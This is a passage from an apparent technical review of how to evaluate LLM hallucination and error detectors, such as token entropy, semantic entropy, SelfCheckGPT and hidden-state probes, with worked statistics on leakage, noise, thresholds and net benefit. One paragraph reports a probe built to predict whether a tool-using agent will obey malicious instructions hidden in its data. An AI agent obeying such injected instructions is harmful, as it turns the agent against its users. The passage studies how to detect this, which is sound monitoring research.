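|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.10 | 0.15 |
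| Unique to token entropy | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unique to the probe | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Synergistic | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Adding the probe to token entropy improves the score by 0.05 in both columns. Whether that gain counts as unique or synergistic information depends on the definition of redundancy, but the benefit of using both signals is the same either way.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. No measure can have every property researchers want, because some of those properties are incompatible. When the outcome is a pair of independent coin tosses and each signal reveals a different one, Williams and Beer's original measure assigns the signals one bit of redundant information, although they have nothing in common. Halder and colleagues instead take A's unique information to be the smallest amount that A could add to B across all joint distributions that preserve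 each signal's own relationship with the outcome. In the coin example, this gives each signal one bit of unique information and no redundancy.

Detector scores are usually continuous, so a researcher has to bin them or model their distribution, and that choice also affects the estimates. Halder and colleagues group numerical representations of reasoning steps into discrete categories. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses neural networks to estimate how image and text inputs contribute to a model's predictions, correct or not. No published study seems to have applied partial information decomposition to detector scores with correctness as the outcome.

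## When a measured gain, or its absence, misleads

Adding a detector to a baseline can raise AUROC even when the detector measures nothing that the baseline doesn't. It can also leave AUROC almost unchanged even though the detector catches errors that the baseline misses.

### Two noisy readings of the same uncertainty

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the first problem with ice cream. Swimming pool deaths rise on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49, and it disappeared once the regression included the recorded temperature. When the regression used people's ratings of how hot it felt instead, a significant correlation of 0.33 remained. The ratings were a very noisy measure of temperature,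 so ice cream sales still carried information about the weather that the ratings missed. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales seemed to help predict deaths even after the regression included the ratings.

Token entropy may be noisy in a similar way. Rewording a question can change the entropy without making the answer more likely to be wrong. Suppose two signals each consist of the model's underlying uncertainty plus independent noise. Each has an AUROC of 0.80, and their correlation within each class is 0.67. The formula for combined scores gives D² = 2 × 1.417/1.67 = 1.70, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.82. The second signal adds 0.02 only because combining the two averages out some of the noise.

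That is about the average gain Gabriel and Wang found from adding semantic agreement to first-token entropy. The two signals had an average correlation of 0.67 across all answers. The within-class correlation is probably lower, in which case combining two noisy readings of the same property should help even more. The result therefore gives little reason to think that semantic agreement detects a second property.

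A buyer can use the gain whatever its source, though a second measurement of token entropy might provide the same gain for less money. A researcher can't conclude from the gain that the detector has found something new.

A larger sample makes the false conclusion that a predictor adds information more likely, because the regression has more power to detect the leftover association. In one set of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, both measures had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 60% of the variation in each was noise. A predictor that added no new information was statistically significant 19% of the time with 300 cases, and 76% of the time with 30,000 cases and weaker correlations.

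The simplest remedy is to average several readings of the baseline. In the example above, averaging token entropy over five rewordings of each question would give an AUROC of 0.837, and adding the detector would raise it only to 0.839. The correlation between the readings can also be used to estimate their reliability. A more thorough option is a latent-variable model, which treats the readings as signs of one hidden quantity, estimates the noise in each, and tests whether the detector helps predict errors after accounting for that quantity.

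With only one reading, a researcher can assume a range of reliabilities and see where the conclusion changes. Westfall and Yarkoni did this for two questionnaires that measure agreeableness. Each predicted illegal drug use beyond the other only if both had a reliability of at least 0.92, but their estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79. Allowing for noise also requires more data. When the new measure and the baseline overlap heavily, detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 takes about 800 cases if the baseline is perfectly reliable, about 1,600 if its reliability is 0.8, and probably tens of thousands if it is 0.4.

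### Baselines that are too simple

A detector can also appear to add more than it does when the baseline model misrepresents how risk varies with a signal, as in the earlier example where very short and very long answers were both risky. A researcher can check for this by refitting the baseline signals with a flexible method, such as an ensemble of decision trees, before adding the detector. If the detector's gain shrinks, part of the original gain came from compensating for the baseline model's poor fit.

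Text baselines have a more general version of this problem. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed model's hidden states depend entirely on the text it has processed. A probe would therefore add nothing to an ideal classifier that had all of that text. Real text classifiers are far from ideal, so a probe can still be useful, but the gain from adding it measures what a particular text classifier missed.

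### Choices made on the test data

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used models of brain-wave recordings to measure how much a probe's score rises when researchers choose its layer on the test data. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best score by an average of 0.034 across 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in one of them. In nine of the 36, a middle layer seemed better than the model's output when chosen on test data but was worse when chosen on validation data.

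The bias can also be negligible. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried ten probe sizes and found a difference of only 0.005 on one model, while on another the stricter procedure gave the higher score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) avoids the bias by choosing the layer within each training set. Over 50 splits, this procedure selected layer 30 sixteen times and layer 29 thirteen times, which suggests that neighbouring layers are so close that which one scores best on any one test set is partly due to chance.

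A threshold chosen on the test answers can also mislead, because it will meet its false-alarm limit on those answers even if it exceeds the limit on new ones. Gao set thresholds for monitoring a tool-using agent on separate data, aiming to keep false alarms below 10%, but the main probe-based monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

### The same question in training and test data

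Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured how much AUROC can rise when answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets. They had ten answers to each question, so randomly assigning 75% of answers to training puts about 94% of questions in both sets. Compared with a split by question, this raised the AUROC of two trained detectors by 0.024 to 0.133. An untrained baseline such as token entropy gets no such benefit, so the leak can exaggerate a trained detector's gain over the baseline.

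Splitting questions about the same person between training and test data can also cause a leak. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a small neural network on Mistral's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.681 when all questions about a person stayed on one side of the split, and 0.867 when they didn't. Another detector rose only from 0.824 to 0.846, so the neural network outscored it only when there was a leak.

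A leak can also hide a real signal. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe trained on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. For 74% of the test replies, the other half of the pair was in the training data. The probe tended to give these replies the label it had learned for the other half, which was always wrong because the two labels in a pair are opposite. It was right only 21.75% of the time, but did better than chance once the researcher kept both replies from each pair in the same split.

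Some datasets show no such effect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping all variants of a problem changed AUROC by no more than 0.003 on any of five models. But grouping is easy, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Question difficulty as an omitted predictor

Suppose a model answers 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones incorrectly, and a test has equal numbers of each. A detector that flags every hard question has an AUROC of 0.74, even if it doesn't use the answers at all. If the baseline doesn't include difficulty, the detector's measured gain will include the effect of difficulty.

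Kazei describes a benchmark that mixes easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. Whether the model answers correctly then depends almost entirely on the question's age, so a probe that only detects a mention of 2025 will seem to predict correctness. Kazei added obscure older questions, which the model often gets wrong, to separate correctness from age.

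A researcher can add measures of difficulty to the baseline. In Kirin's looped-model study, doing so left one gain over the baseline unresolved. But question length, topic and the number of reasoning steps are noisy measures of difficulty, so a detector's measured gain may still come partly from differences in difficulty that they miss.

A within-question comparison keeps question difficulty from inflating a detector's score. It measures how often the detector scores a wrong answer above a right answer to the same question, so a detector that uses only the question scores 0.5. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TruthfulQA, Sharma and colleagues found that one detector's score fell from 0.775 to 0.678 in this comparison, and their own detector's fell from 0.878 to 0.821. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the first detector's score rose from 0.799 to 0.827, so difficulty doesn't always inflate the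 score.

This comparison uses only questions that have both right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy automatically gets 0.5 on it, because every answer to a question receives the same score. A detector that recognises hard questions may still be enough for someone who wants to send those questions to a person, as long as simple facts about the question don't identify them equally well.

### Too few cases to see a gain

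When one class is much smaller than the other, the precision of an AUROC depends mainly on m, the number of cases in the smaller class. With bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.22/√m. The gain in AUROC has a smaller standard error because both models are scored on the same cases. If their AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gain is √(2 × 0.2), or 0.63, times that of a single AUROC.

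To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the true increment must be about 2.8 standard errors.

| Cases in the smaller class | Standard error of AUROC | Standard error of increment | Smallest increment likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

In a test with only ten cases, a detector would have to raise AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92 for the improvement to be likely to show. *Does the Ranking Hold?* found the word-overlap baseline statistically tied with sampling methods, but it had only 12 correct answers from one model and 5 from the other.

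A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models perform equally well. Suppose the measured gain is 0.005. With 10 cases, the 90% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.08, and with 500 cases it runs from −0.005 to 0.015. Neither result is significant, but only the second rules out a gain of 0.02.

An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, then tests whether the increment is below the margin and whether it is above minus the margin, each at the 5% level. The increment passes both tests exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and the margin. To conclude that a detector adds too little to matter, the researcher needs only the first test. The standard errors above are rough for very small increments, so a bootstrap interval is safer.

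### Ceiling effects

A strong baseline leaves less room for improvement. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that a significant predictor may barely change AUROC when the baseline's AUROC is already high. In the earlier worked example, an uncorrelated detector with an AUROC of 0.70 raised the baseline from 0.80 to 0.839. The same detector would raise a baseline of 0.95 only to 0.958. Adding the detector reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by about a fifth in the first case and a sixth in the second, so its contributions are more similar than the increments of 0.039 and 0.008 suggest.

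Switching to percentages doesn't solve this. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, adding one new predictor to a model raised its AUROC by 2.3% but raised a scaled measure of the accuracy of its probabilities by 12.4%. The number of extra errors caught at a chosen threshold is easier to interpret.

### Value at low false-alarm rates

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor that checks thousands of harmless outputs for each harmful one can use only the strictest. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that the share of bad cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate can matter more than AUROC. Many studies don't report that share. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, leaves testing under strict false-alarm limits to future work.

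A small gain in AUROC, which averages over all false-alarm rates, can accompany a large gain at a particular rate. Gao reports that adding a probe to a word-based classifier raised AUROC from 0.940 to 0.957 on a test of whether prompts were high-stakes. With thresholds set to keep false alarms below 5%, the share of high-stakes prompts caught rose from 38% to 64%, a gain of 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% limit, the gain was only 8 points, and its interval included zero.

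A high AUROC can also overstate a detector's usefulness. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether a tool-using agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attack succeeded. Each case contained ten attempts, and the limit applied to the whole case, which is stricter than applying it to each attempt. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten harmless attempts would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

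Stricter limits on false alarms also require more harmless examples. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ, so 95% confidence requires 59 cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set a threshold at this confidence even for a 10% limit.

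### Confident errors

An error that a model repeats every time has a semantic entropy of zero. No right answer can have a lower entropy, so the AUROC of semantic entropy on such errors should be no higher than 0.5. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that models repeated in all 15 samples, and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Probes trained on repeated errors from the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86, and probes trained on a different dataset scored 0.69 to 0.79.

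The study didn't fit nested models, but a probe that works where semantic entropy doesn't is likely to add something. The overall gain may still look small. If 5% of errors are ones the model repeats across samples, and a detector raises AUROC on them from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing the other scores, overall AUROC rises by 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. This is below a margin of 0.02, even though the detector may be the only warning of those errors.

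Confident errors aren't necessarily rare. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of the hallucinations they produced despite knowing the right answer. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Researchers should therefore report a detector's gain over the baseline separately for low-entropy answers, using a cutoff fixed in advance.

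### Is a small gain worth paying for?

A gain too small to change any decision has no practical value, even if it is statistically significant. If a company checks every answer with at least a 10% risk of error, a detector that raises one answer's estimated risk from 40% to 60% doesn't change whether the company checks it. The detector may still measure something new, even though the company has no use for it.

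Net benefit is a medical measure that counts only changes in decisions. It depends on pₜ, the lowest risk of error at which the company would check an answer. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines it in medical terms, which translate to

net benefit = (errors caught − false alarms × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)) / number of answers.

A pₜ of 0.1 means the company would accept nine false alarms to catch one error, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains. The table applies this trade-off to the company with 10,000 answers a day, 500 of them wrong, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before. It gives net benefit per 10,000 answers, in units of errors caught.

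| AUROC | Errors caught | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (token entropy) | 243 | 1,051 | 127 |
| 0.82 | 264 | 1,049 | 147 |
| 0.862 | 307 | 993 | 196 |

If the vendor charges $100 a day, the company pays about $4.80 for each additional error caught at an AUROC of 0.82, after allowing for false alarms, and about $1.40 at 0.862. If catching an error is worth $3 to the company, it should buy the detector only at the higher AUROC.

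Calculating net benefit requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. *Decision curve analysis* cites two models for prostate cancer with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUROC gave somewhat inaccurate probabilities, so AUROC alone couldn't show which was more useful. A detector can also have a higher net benefit than its AUROC suggests. At a strict threshold, a gain of 0.02 in AUROC might come with a large rise in errors caught, as in Gao's test of high-stakes prompts.

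### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The increment shrinks when the baseline uses several readings | Noise in the baseline | Estimate reliability and fit a latent-variable model |
| The increment shrinks with a flexible baseline model | Wrong functional form | Refit the baseline with curves or decision trees |
| One layer does much better than its neighbours | Layer chosen on test data | Choose the layer within the training data |
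| False alarms exceed their limit on new data | Threshold chosen on test data, or data that differ from those used to set it | Set the threshold on separate data like those in use |
| AUROC falls when the data are split by question | Same question in training and test data | Group related questions and answers |
| Accuracy is far below chance | Pairs with opposite labels split between training and test data | Keep pairs together |
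| The detector works across questions but not within them | Question difficulty | Add difficulty to the baseline and compare answers within questions |
| The interval includes both zero and the margin | Too few cases in the smaller class | Collect more cases, then run an equivalence test |
| A significant predictor barely changes a high AUROC | Ceiling effect | Count the extra errors caught |
| AUROC barely changes but strict thresholds catch more | Value limited to low false-alarm rates | Report detection at the rate the monitor will use |
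| The overall gain is small but low-entropy errors show a large one | Value limited to confident errors | Report low-entropy answers separately |
| The gain is significant but decisions stay the same | No practical value at the chosen threshold | Calculate net benefit and cost per extra error caught |

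## Testing hallucination detectors that read the output

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both need several answers to the same question, while token entropy needs only one. How much the extra answers help beyond token entropy seems to depend on the kind of answer the model gives.

### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues draw the ten samples at a temperature of 1 so that the answers can vary. The first answer starts a group. The second language model compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, and the answer joins the first group that matches in meaning or starts a new one if none matches. The researchers then rescale the groups' probabilities to sum to 1 and compute the entropy.

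The answer being tested is an eleventh, generated at a temperature of 0.1 to keep it close to the model's best guess. Grouping the ten samples takes 18 judgements if they all agree (nine comparisons in two directions) and can take 90 if they all differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimator to reduce the computation.

The grouping is meant to keep differences in wording from counting as doubt. When asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, Llama 2 Chat 70B answered the industrial sector each time but worded it differently. Ordinary entropy flagged the answer, but semantic entropy didn't. The grouping can also fail. The same model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The judge put these in separate groups, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer.

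Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The answers were single sentences averaging 96 characters. This is good evidence that grouping by meaning helps someone who has already sampled several answers. But the ordinary entropy in this comparison uses the probabilities of whole answers, so the result doesn't show how semantic entropy compares with the token entropies of one answer, or what it adds to them.

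### How SelfCheckGPT works

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a longer answer separately. Manakul and colleagues draw 20 more answers to the same prompt and measure how well they support the sentence. They tried five ways to do this:

- measure how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample;
- write multiple-choice questions about the answer and see whether the samples lead to the same choices;
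- build a simple word-frequency model from the samples and see how probable it makes the sentence;
- use a classifier trained to recognise contradictions;
- ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

For each sample, the classifier gives a raw score c for contradiction and e for entailment. The probability of contradiction is exp(c)/(exp(c) + exp(e)), and the sentence's score is the average of this probability over the 20 samples. When a language model does the checking, each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1, so a sentence giving a birthplace that 6 of the 20 samples fail to support would score 0.3.

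The test data were 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, averaging eight sentences and 185 tokens each. For a passage of that length, the method generates about 3,700 extra tokens and makes 160 comparisons. In the last version, each comparison is a separate model call.

The study measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 0.730 for random scores because annotators found false information in 73% of the sentences. GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 0.832. The paper calls them a strong baseline but reports considerably higher scores for SelfCheckGPT. Token probabilities from a different model, LLaMA, did noticeably worse.

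### First-token entropy as a rival

Gabriel and Wang argue that for short factual answers, sampling is an expensive way to estimate something the model has already computed. The first meaningful token often commits the model to a particular name or number. Their score takes the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and computes

φ = 1 − H/log 100,

where H is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. It is 1 when all the probability is on one token and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The two invented distributions used earlier to introduce token entropy would score 0.96 and 0.70.

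The next table gives the results for each model on PopQA and TriviaQA, with 1,000 questions per row. The gain is the rise in AUROC from adding semantic agreement to first-token entropy.

| Questions | Model | Share correct | First-token AUROC | Semantic agreement AUROC | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.76 | 0.017 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.59 | 0.009 |
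| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.74 | 0.019 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.54 | 0.045 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Mean | | 42% | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.67 | 0.021 |

First-token entropy scored higher in every row, and its lead was statistically significant in three of the six. It also beat a score that averaged 0.752 and was based on how often the ten samples began with the same word as the main answer. Both scores use the start of the answer, but ten samples give only a rough estimate of probabilities that the model computes exactly.

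The paper concludes that semantic agreement provides only a marginal gain. That seems fair for PopQA, where the average gain is 0.013, but less so for TriviaQA, where it is 0.029. On average, first-token entropy alone misranks 18% of pairs of right and wrong answers, and adding semantic agreement corrects about one in nine of those errors. For Mistral on TriviaQA, it corrects one in six. A company with few answers to check might well find that improvement worth paying for.

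Gabriel and Wang give no confidence intervals for the gains. A rough calculation from the numbers of right and wrong answers, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUROC estimates, gives standard errors of 0.006 to 0.010. By that estimate, the gain of 0.045 is clearly above zero, but the gain of 0.009 isn't. They also appear to have fitted and scored the combined model on the same questions, which inflates the gains, though probably not by much with only two predictors. As discussed earlier, combining two noisy measurements of the same uncertainty could also produce gains of this size.

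A more serious limit is that the results may not extend to long answers. The prompt asked for as few words as possible, and the answers stopped at 32 tokens. A model that replies in full sentences may begin by restating the question, so its first token would not reflect its confidence in the fact. Even in a short answer, the model can be unsure about what follows the first token. For example, it may be sure that a president's first name was John but not which John he was.

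*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* scores the whole answer instead, combining its average token entropy with its highest token entropy. The score needs only one answer, and across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several samples. Combining it with those methods could still improve detection.

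### Four detectors on two small models

*Does the Ranking Hold?* tested whether the usual ranking of detectors holds for models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. It ran Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 200 TriviaQA questions each. The table gives AUROCs with 95% intervals.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between samples | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
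| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |

The paper describes the word-overlap baseline as needing no sampling, but in its method the baseline compares the main answer with five sampled ones. The only computation the baseline saves is running the model that compares meanings. The detector based on token probabilities needs the least compute of those in the table.

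Before the run, the researchers predicted that the word-overlap score would fall inside the confidence interval of at least one of the other two sampling methods on at least one of the two models. It did so on both models. The prediction was almost certain to succeed, because any word-overlap score from 0.499 to 0.883 on Llama would have confirmed it.

The intervals are wide because Llama got only 12 questions right and Qwen only 5, too few to show whether semantic entropy or word overlap is better on either model. AUROC averages over the right answers, so each of Qwen's counts for a fifth. Moving one of them from the best position to the worst would change AUROC by 0.20, ten times the gap between the two methods on Qwen. On Llama, word overlap leads by 0.145, and changing the ranks of two right answers could account for the whole lead.

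The same applies to the paper's main result, that the ranking of detectors reverses from one model to the other. The rank correlation is −0.80, but with only four detectors, one at least that far from zero would occur by chance a third of the time. Still, the study gives no evidence that rankings carry over between models, so choosing a detector based on tests on another model is risky.

The low accuracy is suspicious. Gabriel and Wang's models, which are two to three times larger, answered 52% to 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 6.0% and 2.5% in the audit. The audit counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly or shared enough words with it. This rule may have rejected correct answers written as full sentences, the problem described earlier for ROUGE labels. If so, word overlap between samples had an unfair advantage as a detector, because short answers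 are more likely both to match the reference and to recur word for word across samples.

The researchers identified a labelling failure on their second benchmark, TruthfulQA. They labelled each answer by its word overlap with the benchmark's multiple-choice options, and all four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. By these labels, the models were right about 60% of the time, although published results for models of this size are below 30%. The researchers attribute the low detector scores to the labels rather than the detectors. The labels do look wrong, but the detectors might have scored badly even with correct labels, since a model that has learned one of the benchmark's misconceptions may repeat it in every sample. Relabelling the same answers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

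### Counting phrases in the training data

A model may be more likely to make up an answer about something it rarely saw in training. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* tested whether checking how often text appeared in the training data improves detection beyond log-probability alone. It used RedPajama-INCITE-7B, one of the few models with public training data, and built a searchable index of 1.3 trillion tokens.

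The baseline had one feature, the average log-probability of the answer. The larger feature set added the average log-probability of the question and the most promising phrase counts. Some were raw counts of how often phrases from the question, or the whole answer, occur in the training data. Others were n-gram scores, which measure how often a sequence of words continues the way it does in the text. On their own, the counts for questions had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on the two sets of open questions.

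The table gives accuracy for a small decision tree on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with the standard deviation over five random splits.

| Questions | Log-probability | With raw counts | With n-gram scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.772 ± 0.025 |
| NQ-Open | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.552 ± 0.141 |
| CoQA (answers from a passage) | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.712 ± 0.008 |

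The paper concludes that phrase counts are weak predictors alone but give modest gains when combined with log-probability. "Modest" may overstate the gains for TriviaQA and CoQA. With a neural network instead of the tree, raw counts changed accuracy by 0.005 on TriviaQA and −0.003 on CoQA.

NQ-Open is the only set with a large gain, but its published accuracies all fit test sets of just 33 answers. A single threshold on log-probability scored 0.642, better than the baseline tree, which reduces the gain from 0.139 to 0.085. Many of the wrong answers were not really answers, because the model had written "Q:" as if starting a new question. One tree in the paper uses n-gram scores to isolate 57 such cases, but a rule that looks for "Q:" would catch them without an index of the training data. When the researchers labelled the answers with ROUGE-L instead, accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 0.501 to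 0.610, so the larger feature set may still add something.

Even that gain may not come from phrase counts, because the larger feature set also includes the log-probability of the question. A fair test would include that feature in the baseline too.

### Entities in long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so one score for the whole text is of limited use. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 157 biographies by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 "entities", short units such as a date or a place name. About 15% of the entities were hallucinated. They computed five scores from the token probabilities of other models, and the next table gives the results for Llama3-8B. Precision is the share of flagged entities that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated entities that were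 flagged. Both are measured at the threshold with the best F1.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Token entropy flagged far too many entities. Only 17% of those it flagged were hallucinated, barely more than if it had flagged entities at random. One reason is that names are hard to predict even when they are correct. SAR does better by giving more weight to words whose removal changes the sentence's meaning. Focus scores only keywords, such as names and nouns. It adjusts for how rare each word is and raises a word's score if the model's attention links it to earlier suspicious words.

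These results show that context can improve on raw token probabilities, but they probably make token entropy look weaker than it is. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, while the probabilities came from other models, and a name that Llama considers unlikely may have had a high probability under ChatGPT. The SelfCheckGPT study found that this kind of substitution made detection worse.

Some of Focus's lead also comes from ignoring words like "he" and "on". The dataset counts these as correct entities, so ignoring them improves the score without detecting any falsehoods. Hallucinations were also more common later in a sentence, with a rate of 9% among the first six words, 25% in the middle and 36% among the last six. If these groups were equally large, position alone would separate hallucinated words from others with an AUROC of about 0.67, the same as SAR's score for entities. Yeh and colleagues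 didn't include word type or position as baselines, so it isn't clear how much Focus adds to them.

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so it can't be applied directly to entities. To use it on biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method beat both a version of P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was true. GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so they didn't compare the method with token entropy. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses token entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy as baselines for probes.

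### Which tasks favour which signal

Several recent methods combine the two kinds of signal. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adjusts a form of semantic entropy for uncertainty in the probabilities of the sampled answers and reports better detection. *From Tokens to Semantics* compares 13 methods on seven datasets, so it is more useful for seeing where each signal works.

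Its TopK score averages token entropy over ten samples and adds the variance in confidence across them. CoCoA, an earlier method, multiplies the model's uncertainty about its main answer by how much the samples differ from that answer in meaning. Stacked is a classifier trained on many token features and a few semantic ones. The table gives AUROCs for one version of each method on GPT-4.1-mini and leaves out a dataset with only 30 questions.

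| Task | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.508 | 0.747 | 0.704 | 0.763 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.654 | 0.532 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.504 | 0.664 | 0.696 | 0.621 |
| Answers from a passage (SQuAD) | 0.454 | 0.451 | 0.546 | 0.758 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.504 | 0.611 | 0.516 | 0.571 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.760 |

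Token-level signals work best on precise facts. In one finance question, the wrong answer has the right day and month but the wrong year. The sampled answers look almost identical as a whole, but the token probabilities can still indicate uncertainty about the year. Giving TopK three candidate tokens at each step instead of one helps here, raising its score from 0.621 to 0.721.

Comparing meanings works best on ambiguous questions. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the jurisdiction, so a question about it has several acceptable answers. CoCoA scored highest on the dataset of ambiguous questions for all four language models in the study, although its interval for GPT-4.1-mini, roughly 0.57 to 0.76, overlaps TopK's. On SQuAD, much of Stacked's high score comes from answer length, its strongest feature.

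Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and a purely semantic score did so in one. None of the 13 methods is a classifier trained on token features alone for every question, so Stacked's advantage could come from its labels and extra token features rather than from combining the signals. Each dataset also has at most 200 questions, and the leading method's interval always overlapped another method's.

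The study probably understates what semantic entropy can do, because it grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, not by whether they imply each other. Two answers that differ only in a year have very similar embeddings, so they can end up in the same group, whereas an entailment model should separate them. This may partly explain why semantic entropy is near chance on most rows here but averaged 0.790 in the original paper.

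The benefit of sampling depends on the length of the answer as well as its subject. For answers of a few words, first-token entropy is hard to beat, and sampling adds little. The case for sampling is stronger for full sentences, where wording varies more, and for long passages, where each claim needs its own score. However, researchers have tested sampling least against a well-fitted token baseline on these longer answers.

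## Testing probes that predict errors from hidden states

Unlike the sampling methods, an error probe needs only one answer. Some probes use only the hidden states from the question, so they can predict an error before the answer begins. The argument for error probes is that hidden states contain signs of an error that the output doesn't show. An ideal text classifier would catch every error a probe could, so researchers can only test whether a probe catches errors that token probabilities, facts about the question and ordinary text classifiers miss. A high AUROC isn't enough to show that it does, as the results for SAPLMA and DRIFT on HaluBench showed.

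Three studies fitted a baseline with and without hidden states and measured the difference. In the largest, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 models. Kirin gave school mathematics and synthetic logic questions to Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same layers four times for each token. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used physics problems and predicted whether irrelevant details would lower a model's confidence in the right answer.

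| Test | Cases in smaller class | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Gain from hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 23,837 | Eleven text features | 0.778 | 0.037 (0.034 to 0.040) |
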